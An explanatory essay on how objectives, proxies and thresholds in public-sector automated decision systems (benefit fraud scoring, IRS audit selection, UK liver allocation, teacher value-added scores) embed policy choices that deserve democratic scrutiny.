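# Democratic scrutiny of objectives, proxies and thresholds in automated decisions

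## How an automated decision is built and who makes its choices

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that an official uses to make one. Public agencies use these systems, for example, to rank homeless people for housing and to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Before a system handles its first case, people decide what it should achieve, which measurable quantity stands in for that aim, and what score leads to action. They continue to change these settings once the system is running. Their choices affect everyone the system scores, but many of these people are unelected and publish nothing about the choices they make. Democratic scrutiny means that the public and its representatives can know of such a choice, hear reasons for it, authorise or contest it, and have it revised.

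### From a law to a list of files

A hypothetical benefits office has 10,000 claimants. It has overpaid 500 of them, some through fraud and some through honest mistakes, but it does not know which 500. Investigators cannot open every file, so the office wants software to choose which ones they open.

The work starts with a purpose in law. Suppose the legislature has told the office to pay every claimant the correct amount. From a meeting of 78 researchers and practitioners, Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* that turning such a duty into a program takes more than coding the rule. Somebody also has to decide what the software should pursue.

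In this case the agency's managers choose the objective, which is the quantity that the system should make as large or as small as possible. They want the files that investigators open to include as many overpaid claimants as possible. This objective leaves out underpaid claimants, whom the law also protects, so the objective and the statutory purpose need separate names. The managers also need a more specific objective than accuracy, because software that flagged nobody would be right about 9,500 of the 10,000 claimants but would find no overpaid ones. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make the same point in the textbook chapter *Classification* about a program that always predicts no fatal traffic accident.

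The office cannot look up who is overpaid. It does have records of past investigations, so a data scientist uses "an investigator recorded an overpayment" instead. That is a proxy: a recorded quantity that people use in place of something they cannot observe directly. The particular proxy that a model learns to predict is its target variable. This one has obvious weaknesses, since the records cover only files that somebody once chose to open, and investigators make mistakes. The input data are something else, namely the facts about a new claimant that go into the software, such as declared earnings or the length of the claim. (Discrimination lawyers also use "proxy" for an input, such as a postcode, that tracks race.)

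Next the data scientist, who may work for the agency or for a company that sells to it, has to turn the inputs into a score, the number the system gives to a case. One way is to train a program, which searches past cases for the combination of inputs that best predicts the target variable. The result is a learned model. The other way is for people to write a fixed formula, such as two points for a change of address and three for irregular earnings. *Classification* uses the body mass index as an example of a fixed formula. The index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. It involves no training, but a clinic could still treat everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes.

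Suppose the office trains a model, and that to keep the arithmetic simple the model gives only three different scores.

| Score | Files with that score | Overpaid claimants among them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 300 | 180 |
| 20 per cent | 700 | 140 |
| 2 per cent | 9,000 | 180 |

These scores are calibrated, meaning that of the claimants with a score of 20 per cent, one in five turns out to have had too much money. Calibration matters if the office wants to apply one rule to everybody, because the score must then mean the same thing for every person, as a University of Toronto course page explains. A real office could check its scores only against its recorded findings, so any fault in the proxy would carry over into the check.

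The threshold is the score at or above which the system or the official acts. It is a rule the office applies to every file's estimated score, and the office can change it without changing the model. At a threshold of 20 per cent, investigators open 1,000 files and find 320 overpaid claimants. The other 680 are false positives, people the office wrongly acts on. The 180 overpaid claimants with scores of 2 per cent are false negatives, people it wrongly passes over. Raising the threshold to 60 per cent reduces false positives to 120 but increases false negatives to 320.

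A system in use at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's benefits ministry, has the same two parts. The department's public record *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a learned model that scans claimants' messages to their case managers for signs of a risk of harm. The software searches for certain words and phrases, multiplies them by weights, and marks a message as urgent if the result is over "the chosen threshold", a phrase that PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) quotes from the record.

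The threshold may be a vendor's default or a figure picked by a senior official. A formula can derive it from the relative weights given to the two errors, but somebody has to supply the weights. Often the person with most influence is a front-line manager who knows how many files the team can open. If the team can open 300, the budget has set the threshold at 60 per cent, possibly without any discussion. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) models this effect mathematically. When an agency serves ranked groups in order, the cut-off falls where the resources run out.

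Flagged files then go to investigators, and managers write the rules of use. These rules cover whether investigators may see the score, whether they must explain closing a flagged file, and whether they have an override, which lets them replace the system's result in a single case. An update is any change to the objective, proxy, model, threshold or rules of use after launch. A data scientist might retrain the model on last year's findings as routine maintenance, without having to tell anyone outside the team.

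### Who decides in practice

This division of labour is less clear when an agency buys its system. Governments buy most of their AI tools from outside companies (Johnson, Eslami and colleagues, 2024), so a vendor's staff may have chosen the target variable before the agency saw the product. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes American agencies that mostly have no say in, or knowledge of, how a purchased system handles uncertainty or which type of error it favours.

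In a 2018 study, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman used open-records requests to ask 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Some others cited trade secrecy, so an agency that supplied nothing may still have had information. But secrecy does not explain why most had no record even of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how anyone would measure success. The study is several years old and covers only the United States.

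When a public body builds a system in house, there is no vendor, but the public does not necessarily learn more about the system. The DWP also runs a learned model that is similar to the invented one. It scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums that support people until their first benefit payment. The department paid 1.4 million of them in 2024–25. According to the official record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, no outside company is involved. A team called the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service owns the model. The target variable comes from the outcomes of past advances, and the output is the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee approves or declines the requests that the model rates as high risk.

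Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* describes the model as flagging claimants whose scores are above a threshold, but the record does not give that threshold. The department also withheld its account of the training data, citing the freedom-of-information exemption for material that could hamper crime prevention. Public officials made these choices themselves, but the record does not show how suspicious a request has to look before somebody holds it up.

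### Telling a policy choice from a technical one

No legislature could debate every line of code, so legislators need a way to identify the choices that deserve scrutiny. A useful test is whether two competent engineers who agree on all the facts would still disagree because they value outcomes differently. If so, it is a policy choice, and engineering skill gives neither of them a better claim to decide it. Otherwise, the choice is technical and expertise can settle it.

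Whatever they think about welfare, both engineers will want to test the office's model on files it did not learn from, because a model can fit its training cases so closely that it looks far better than it is. They disagree about the threshold even though both accept the figures in the table, and more data will not settle the disagreement. One wants 60 per cent, because an investigation frightens innocent people and may hold up their rent. The other wants 20 per cent, because the money belongs to the public and an investigation may be only a letter and an interview. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 20 per cent finds 140 more overpaid claimants and causes 560 more needless investigations, or four for each extra claimant found.

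It is harder to say whether handling missing data is a technical choice. Some files have gaps in the earnings history, and the data scientist can either fill each gap with a typical value or let the model use the gap itself as an input. At first the engineers may disagree only about which method predicts better, which they can test. But suppose the second method finds slightly more overpayments by giving higher scores to people in casual work, whose records have more gaps. The engineers may then disagree about whether the gain justifies the burden on that group. Whether the choice is technical depends on consequences that nobody knows until somebody compares the two methods. An office that never compares them will probably treat the choice as technical by default.

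Scholars disagree about how to classify such cases. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, distinguishes administrative errors, which include problems of data selection, from political errors, which are failures to define and authorise trade-offs between values such as equity and efficiency. Mulligan and Bamberger instead count the choice of training data among the design decisions that embed policy, along with what the system optimises, the target variable, the type of model, and how staff interact with the system. The missing earnings suggest that neither classification holds for every data choice.

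A more basic objection is that no choice is free of values. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that technical choices are value-laden because they tend to promote characteristics that designers find desirable, including the sparing use of resources. That seems right, but it is compatible with the engineers' test, which is only whether people's values differ enough to change the choice, and hardly anyone favours wasting computing power.

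The law can also settle a choice that engineers would otherwise make. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to deliberate and give reasons when a design choice limits their future discretion and reflects a normative judgement rather than a requirement of statute or scientific knowledge. If the statute in the invented case ordered an investigation wherever the chance of overpayment was one in five or more, the legislature would already have settled the engineers' disagreement. In *The Hidden Governance in AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jacobs and Mulligan name two clear candidates for public input: turning a vague word such as "appropriate" into a fixed number, and preferring one type of error to the other.

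### What democratic scrutiny involves

Democratic scrutiny of the benefits office has four parts. The first is knowledge: claimants, journalists and legislators can find out that the office acts at a threshold of 20 per cent, and roughly how many people it wrongly investigates or misses as a result. The second is reasons, so the office explains why it prefers 20 per cent to 60. The third is authorisation or contest, meaning that a body answerable to voters approves the choice or outsiders have a real way to challenge it. The fourth is revision, meaning that a successful challenge changes the threshold. An office that published its threshold but ignored all complaints would provide knowledge but little of the other three.

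Authorisation can take several forms. Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), proposes that an agency first justify an algorithm in a written report, which the public or a democratically accountable body must then review and approve. American agencies could use something like rulemaking, in which an agency adopts a binding general rule, usually after publishing notice and taking public comment. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a scheme in which people collectively choose measures and binding targets before a system is finished, and nobody may deploy the system until it meets them. A council might require, for instance, that at least 30 per cent of investigated files contain an overpayment. At the office's 20 per cent threshold, 32 per cent of investigated files contain one, so the threshold would pass narrowly.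 According to the paper, choosing measures and targets together while guaranteeing fairness to the groups affected is an open problem.

In practice, the four parts often arrive separately. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) recounts that the DWP began using its advances model in 2021 and released the official record in December 2025, after years of campaigning and with 17 fields withheld. In that July's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department had given reasons for keeping the model. It also announced that it would retrain the model, which referred non-UK nationals and some age groups more often, although staff did not confirm a correspondingly higher share of those referrals as fraudulent. The public thus received some knowledge and some reasons, but the department itself judged the model "reasonable and proportionate"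 and decided what to revise.

A claimant who learns that her score was 20 per cent, and that irregular earnings raised it, can correct a mistake in her file, but she does not learn how many others the office wrongly investigates or why it accepts that number. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, distinguish people subject to a decision, who can use information to improve their own position, from the public, which needs information about the quality of decisions to supervise those who decide on its behalf.

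Technical auditors check a system against a standard that somebody has already chosen. They could correctly report that the office's scores are calibrated and that the software applies the 20 per cent threshold without fault, even if most voters would reject that threshold.

Human review of individual cases comes only after the software has selected the files. An investigator who opens one of the 680 needless files can close it, but that does not change the threshold. She never sees the 180 overpaid claimants whom the software did not flag, or the underpaid ones whom the objective left out. Santoro calls reliance on such review the "oversight fallacy", because it deals with visible outcomes after others have set the objectives. The DWP describes human decision as the "ultimate safeguard" in its advances model. It does not show the employee the risk rating or disclose that the model made the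 referral. This may well protect applicants from a reviewer who would otherwise defer to the score, but it also means the employee cannot see the model's threshold or target variable and so has no basis for questioning either.

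## Choosing the objective

### From a purpose to one quantity

The managers of the invented benefits office narrowed a duty to pay every claimant correctly to the aim of finding as many overpaid claimants as possible. That objective can rank the same files in the opposite order from a similar-sounding one, recovering as much overpaid money as possible.

Suppose file X has a 20 per cent chance of containing an overpayment of 5,000 euros, and file Y has a 60 per cent chance of containing one of 500 euros. Investigating a hundred files like X would, on average, identify 20 overpaid claimants and bring in 100,000 euros, with 80 needless investigations. A hundred files like Y would identify 60 overpaid claimants and bring in 30,000 euros, with 40 needless investigations. An office that wants to find as many errors as possible would therefore investigate Y first, while one that wants to recover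 as much money as possible would start with X. The predictions are the same under either objective, so managers could not settle which to prefer by making the model more accurate.

Even managers who care only about money must still choose whether to rank cases by the amount each brings in or by the amount per day of an investigator's time. If X takes an investigator four days and Y takes half a day, X brings in 250 euros a day and Y brings in 600, so the daily amount puts Y first again.

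All these versions of the objective leave out underpaid claimants, the hardship that an investigation causes, and any fraud that the threat of investigation deters. Staff who later judge the software by the quantity it maximises will not see these omissions.

Choosing the objective and choosing a measure for it are separate steps, and different mistakes arise in each. When health software predicts how much patients' care will cost instead of how much care they need, the mistake is in the choice of measure.

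### What the US tax agency looks for

The most detailed evidence on how much an objective can matter comes from American tax audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 ordinary audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) carried out on them. The research team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury.

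The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each filer was Black. They used the filer's first name, surname and census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. The method assumes that these three characteristics are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. To check the method, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where people report their own race, and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate.

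Errors in these probabilities could distort the measured gap in audit rates, so the researchers calculated it in two ways. One method weights each return by the probability that its filer is Black, which understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The other fits a straight line relating audit rates to that probability, which overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with higher probabilities face more audits. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, so the true gap should lie between the two results.

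The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap was 0.81 percentage points by one estimate and 1.34 by another, when the overall audit rate was only about half a per cent.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any amount above the tax a person owes. The IRS audits EITC claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim, but this explains only part of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Most of these audits came from an automated program called the Dependent Database, which combines written rules with risk scores and does not use race.

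To find out why, the researchers needed to know what the IRS would have found on returns it never audited. They used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which the IRS had checked randomly chosen returns almost line by line. Using the EITC claims in this sample, they trained models to predict different quantities, ranked the returns by each prediction, and selected the top 1.45 per cent, the real audit rate for claimants. They also ranked the returns by the errors auditors had actually found, to simulate perfect prediction.

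| Basis for selecting EITC returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted underreported tax of every kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| True underreported tax of every kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the objective from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax reversed the gap. Large overclaims usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and these errors are more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because a person who helps support an unmarried partner's child cannot claim that child. An overclaim also cannot exceed the maximum credit. Underreported business income has no such limit, and the EITC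 claimants who underreport the most of it are disproportionately not Black.

The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so this explanation rests partly on inference. But government documents describe the Dependent Database as a search for people who do not qualify for credits, and the simulation with that objective came close to the real audit rates. The objective does not explain the whole gap in audit rates, which was 1.96 percentage points among claimants in reality but only 1.08 when the researchers ranked returns by true overclaims. Prediction errors probably account for some of the difference. For example, birth records lacked information about the father for 53.6 per cent of the children claimed by Black taxpayers, compared with 36.9 per cent of those claimed by other taxpayers, which makes it harder for the IRS to confirm that a Black father's claim is valid.

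As with files X and Y, a model can predict either the probability of an error or its size. An early version of the study suggested that this choice might be the main problem. According to a summary of that version by ITEP (2023), a tax policy institute, looking for any underreporting of at least $100 led to more audits of Black households, while looking for large amounts led to fewer. In the 2024 version, predicting the amount instead of the probability lowers the relative audit rate of Black claimants if the model looks for all underreported tax, but raises it if the model looks for overclaimed credits. The IRS was looking for overclaimed credits, so this choice does not appear to explain the gap.

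The choice between probability and amount can matter a good deal for other groups. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, a companion study of audits by income, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) called this choice "highly consequential".

The IRS's measure of success also mostly counted errors. According to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS judged the Dependent Database mainly by its "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no extra revenue. An audit counts as a change if the taxpayer does not answer the letter, so the IRS could lower the rate by auditing people who do not reply, whether or not they owe anything. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to answer.

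Looking for all underreported tax would cost more per audit. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost of auditing an EITC return with substantial business income at $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Returns with substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 per cent of the EITC returns audited, and the total cost would increase almost tenfold. The extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, although the estimate ignores successful appeals and debts that the IRS never collects. With its existing staff, the agency would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

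The Washington Times (2023) reported in May that the IRS commissioner was considering fewer EITC audits and more on "broader tax issues". In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee that September, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings. It promised to audit far fewer claims for refundable credits by post, and said it had changed how its risk scoring used information about where children live.

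TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, confirms much of this. The division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. It also introduced a new scoring model and began testing a learned model for detecting false business expenses, partly to explore the researchers' findings. But the agency had no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap and no results to report. Fewer audits spare many claimants, but if the software is still designed to find the same errors, it may select the remaining cases in much the same racial proportions.

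The agency has since lost staff it would need for more complicated audits. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year as thousands of auditors and other employees left, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers as of September 2026.

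### How many years of life to count

In Britain, an objective helps determine who receives a donated liver. Until March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation, offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients. It then began offering many livers to named patients across the country, ranking most of these patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which is calculated using fairly simple learned models.

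For each available liver, one model estimates how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and a second estimates how long the patient would survive after receiving that liver. Both count only the next five years. The score is the difference:

*benefit = expected days alive within five years with this liver − expected days alive within five years without it*

According to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor.

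Two invented patients show what the five-year limit does.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next five, without transplant | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Years alive in the next five, with transplant | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| **Gain within five years** | **1.2** | **2.7** |
| Remaining years of life, without transplant | 5 | 2 |
| Remaining years of life, with transplant | 35 | 12 |
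| **Gain over a lifetime** | **30** | **10** |

The score ranks the older patient first, but a lifetime measure would put the younger one ahead. The younger patient ranks lower because she can survive longer without a transplant and because the score counts only the first five years, while most of her gain would come later.

The real scheme moved livers in the direction that this example suggests. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report that donor livers shifted from younger to older patients after the score was introduced. They also report that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and that death rates became equal across ages. So the scheme seems to have achieved something many people would want, while making some younger patients wait longer. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, so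 the score did not create the whole difference.

Critics also objected that the score was hard to understand. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued in a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, that patients and clinicians should be able to see the basis for a decision. The exchange continued in the Journal of Hepatology, where Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), two from the transplant service's statistics department and two from outside it, published a reply on communicating the score's complexity.

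The service revised the score's statistical estimates in October 2022, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. New estimates can correct a bad prediction, but they do not lengthen the period over which the score counts survival. The scheme was still running seven and a half years after its launch. The five-year cap remained in 2025, when the service held a public review and patient groups asked it to give more weight to later years. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) quotes a finding that older patients can have a higher predicted benefit than many severely ill younger ones, even when the older patients do not meet the minimum criteria for joining the waiting list.

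One reason to keep a short horizon is that predictions for the distant future are less reliable, particularly when a scheme has only a few years of data, although PSC Support points out that more data are now available. Another is that a lifetime measure would put many older patients near the back of the queue simply because they have fewer years to gain. Better statistics could show how accurately each measure predicts survival, but not how much a patient's age should matter.

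### Weights among several aims

Most agencies have more than one aim. They can combine several in a single score, but must then decide how much of one aim to give up for another. The liver score already makes this trade-off by subtracting expected survival on the waiting list from expected survival after a transplant, which gives a day of each equal weight. If the service gave waiting-list survival twice the weight, it would favour the patients closest to death more strongly, even when they would gain less from the operation.

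The benefits office could also combine its two objectives. Suppose its managers value each file at the expected number of euros recovered, plus *v* euros for each error they expect to find. File X is then worth 1,000 + 0.2*v*, and file Y is worth 300 + 0.6*v*. The two are equal when *v* is 1,750. Choosing Y over X gives up 700 expected euros and finds 0.4 more errors on average, or 1,750 euros per additional error. Managers should open Y first only if they think finding an error is worth more than that.

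A manager who dislikes this sort of pricing might instead set a minimum, such as requiring that half of all opened files contain an error. But the rule still costs money whenever it makes investigators pass over a file like X, so the office has set a price without calculating it. An official committee can also debate such weights openly, as the one that sets US kidney transplant priorities did.

Agencies often don't state how much weight each objective carries. The IRS division that audits refundable credits planned its work around four objectives, including a low no-change rate. The agency judged its new scoring model by the tax assessed, the revenue protected and the no-change rate. TIGTA found no target for racial disparity alongside these measures. An official choosing between more revenue and a smaller racial disparity would have had no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

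Some apparent trade-offs come from a poor choice of objective. Black, Elzayn and colleagues found that standard techniques for making audit models fairer across income groups sharply reduced performance. The study of racial disparities found that looking for all underreported tax, rather than just overclaimed credits, would detect more underreported tax and reduce the share of audits that fall on Black claimants. Even with the narrower objective, removing six inputs from the researchers' simulated model substantially reduced the racial gap with little loss of performance. The IRS uses a different model and might not get the same result, but an agency should test alternatives like these before it asks the public to accept a trade-off.

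### Written instructions and trained character

Officials who use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions, may never write down a quantity to maximise. The developer optimises various quantities during training, but the agency usually just types an instruction, known as a prompt, which then serves as an objective.

In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported on prompts that an engineer had written to sort contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The engineer worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and used the prompts to instruct a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning candidates for cancellation. The model was to spare direct patient care but mark work several steps removed from it and services that Veterans Affairs employees could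 easily provide.

These sentences contain policy choices, just as a formula does. Maintaining hospital equipment could count as patient care or as several steps removed from it. Whether employees could "easily" take over a service depends on how many there are, what they cost and what else they would have to stop doing. The prompts did not specify how to weigh savings against the risk of disrupting care. When an instruction is vague, the result depends on how the model interprets it.

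That interpretation depends partly on what developers call a model's character, its trained tendencies in how it responds to requests and weighs considerations. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) compares two companies' descriptions of the character they want their models to have. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describes a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", while OpenAI's Model Spec gives more explicit directions and a hierarchy of instructions. (OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five broad values in October 2026, so the contrast is probably smaller now.) An agency that switches from one company's model to another may therefore change its objective in practice without changing its prompt.

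A US executive order directs federal agencies to choose models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Frazier and Reddie argue that the order gives agencies no standard way to judge candidate models. They cite tests by The Washington Post in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time.

They propose to measure "public reasoning fidelity", meaning how closely a model's decisions and reasons match those of an informed public. For each area of government, such as policing or the courts, a committee would write hypothetical cases and assemble the facts and competing arguments. A panel of citizens chosen by lot would decide the cases and give its reasons. Candidate models would receive the same material, and the committee would compare their answers with the panel's. The committee would keep the cases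 secret until the test so developers could not train for them. Agencies would then give significant preference to the models that came closest.

Frazier and Reddie acknowledge several problems. The score rewards similarity to the public, so a model would lose marks for reasoning better than the panel. On abortion or gun control, an average of public opinion might represent almost nobody, so they suggest instead testing whether a model presents the competing views fairly. On technical subjects such as bank capital, the panel would depend heavily on how the committee framed the facts.

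The proposal also leaves out the agency's instruction to the model. A model could match the panel on every test case and still follow a prompt that most of the public would reject. For the Veterans Affairs contracts, citizens would have needed to see the prompts and know which model the engineer used.

### When a statute ranks none of its purposes

An agency often has to choose between goals that the legislature has not ranked. The IRS must collect the tax that people owe and prevent improper payments of credits. A 1998 law also requires it to use fair and equitable treatment of taxpayers as a standard for evaluating employees. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other errors. Federal law requires the IRS to measure improper payments, which means auditing some EITC returns at random, but this requirement does not determine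 how many EITC returns it must select for ordinary audits.

Politicians influenced the IRS's choice of objective. The high rate of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) audits goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in return for tougher enforcement. An advisory group's letter to the Treasury, *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), concluded that outside pressure over overpayments had influenced how IRS staff set audit algorithms.

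The practical argument for letting the agency choose the objective is strong. Software cannot rank returns without one, and Congress could hardly have foreseen the effects of each possible objective when it wrote the law. Officials can also revise an objective faster than legislators can amend a statute. The agency could not run the program if it had to wait for Congress to rank every purpose.

The argument against leaving this choice to the agency is that ranking public purposes is a large part of what people elect legislators to do. In the audit simulations, changing the objective changed which racial group faced more audits. A choice with that effect is hard to regard as an administrative detail, even if nobody at the agency intended the result.

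One possible limit is that an agency may weigh the purposes in its statute but may not ignore any of them. The benefits office would fail this test if it never looked for underpaid claimants. It could reasonably reply that another team does so, because one program need not serve every purpose of an agency. But then somebody has to examine how the agency divides its resources between programs. For example, at least 40 per cent of the IRS's audits of individuals in recent years have been of people claiming the EITC. The IRS has other audit programs, but that does not show that it gave enough weight to other kinds of underreporting.

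Elected leaders can also set priorities without passing a law. In August 2022 the Treasury secretary directed the IRS not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households earning less than $400,000. This was a public decision by an official answerable to the president, but it concerned how many people the IRS audits, not which errors its software should look for among EITC claimants.

Sending the question back to Congress might not produce an answer, because legislators sometimes leave purposes unranked so they can agree on a bill. An agency can still tell them which objective it has chosen and what the alternatives would do, which gives them something specific to accept or reject. The IRS has good reason to hide which details on a return trigger an audit, since dishonest taxpayers could use them to avoid one. It has less reason to hide the objective, and the government has already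 disclosed that the Dependent Database looks for ineligible credit claims.

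## Choosing the proxy that stands in for the aim

An agency that has settled its objective may still be unable to measure it directly. The hypothetical benefits office has records only of the overpayments that investigators caught, and the difference between those and all the overpayments it made affects whom it investigates.

Suppose that 5 per cent of claimants in casual work and 5 per cent of those in salaried jobs are overpaid. Investigators distrusted casual workers, so they opened a random one in five of casual workers' files and a random one in twenty of salaried workers' files. They found every overpayment in the files they opened. The records therefore show overpayments for 1 per cent of casual workers and 0.25 per cent of salaried ones. If the data scientist counts every unopened file as correct, a well-trained model will rate casual workers as four times the risk. Investigators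 will then open more of casual workers' files, and next year's records will seem to confirm the model. Extra suspicion of casual workers thus becomes the office's policy without anyone having decided that they deserve it.

The data scientist could instead train the model only on opened files, where the rate is 5 per cent for both groups. That works here because the investigators picked files at random within each group. If they had picked files on hunches, the opened files would not represent the rest, and the office would have to pay for a random sample, like the one that let researchers estimate what the IRS had missed.

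### Naming the concept and testing the measure

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) proposes that designers of automated systems borrow their method, called measurement modelling. The designer names the concept she wants to measure (the "construct"), writes down how she will measure it (its "operationalisation"), and states the assumptions that connect the two. She tests those assumptions before anyone relies on the measurements.

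Even a concept as simple as monthly income can be hard to measure. Universal Credit payments depend on a claimant's monthly income, which the system calculated by adding up the wages paid in a one-month period whose start depended on the date of the claim. Human Rights Watch reported that someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefit. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have caught this by checking whether a claimant's calculated income stayed the same when the period began on a different date.

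That checks reliability, which means that a measure gives the same answer when what it measures has not changed. Validity means that a measure captures the right thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies these ideas to language models used as judges, links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

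In The Regulatory Review, Jacobs and Mulligan apply the method to EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that many American school districts use to score teachers. The concept is teacher effectiveness, and the measure is the change in pupils' test scores. EVAAS is a learned model, which SAS fits to those scores. In simplified form, its main version assumes that:

*pupil's test score = state or district average + effects of current and past teachers + error*

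The calculation weights each teacher's effect by her share of the pupil's teaching time and treats every teacher as average until there is evidence otherwise. Jacobs and Wallach describe one test of reliability and seven of validity.

| Test | Question | Evidence on teacher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the score stay the same if the teaching has not changed? | A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
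| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Some do, but a swing like that does not |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept, and nothing else? | Test scores leave out much of what teachers do, and teachers' effects may not simply add up |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other trusted measures? | A fifth-grade teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
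| Discriminant validity | Does it partly measure something else? | Scores are systematically lower in poorly funded districts |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the designers did not build in? | One check would be whether high-scoring teachers' pupils later do better outside the tests |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the concept? | Scores that swing widely probably would not |
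| Consequential validity | What happens once people use it? | Teachers have a reason to teach to the test |

Some of this evidence is thin. The two teachers' stories come from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Jacobs and Wallach say only that a "value-added model", a general term for such systems, scored them, so it may not have been EVAAS. Two striking cases also cannot show how often scores change sharply. A district could easily find out by comparing all its teachers' scores over two years. The objection about content does not depend on such cases, because more precise estimates would still leave out whatever the tests leave out.

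The lower scores in poorly funded districts matter most for policy. If they partly reflect a lack of funding, an authority that dismisses low-scoring teachers is partly punishing them for where they work. Jacobs and Mulligan think measurement modelling can alert officials to choices like this. They say such choices need political visibility as well as expertise.

### Health costs and health needs

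The best-known audit of a proxy is probably *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to pick out patients. The industry estimates that such software scores about 200 million people a year.

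The audit examined a widely used learned model that predicted a patient's total medical costs for a year from the previous year's insurance claims. The model did not use race. The hospital assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme and that they would also cost the most. The audit tested the assumption about cost.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. They also had the model's inputs, scores and target variable, which outside auditors rarely get.

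The scores predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 on average, compared with 3.8). They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

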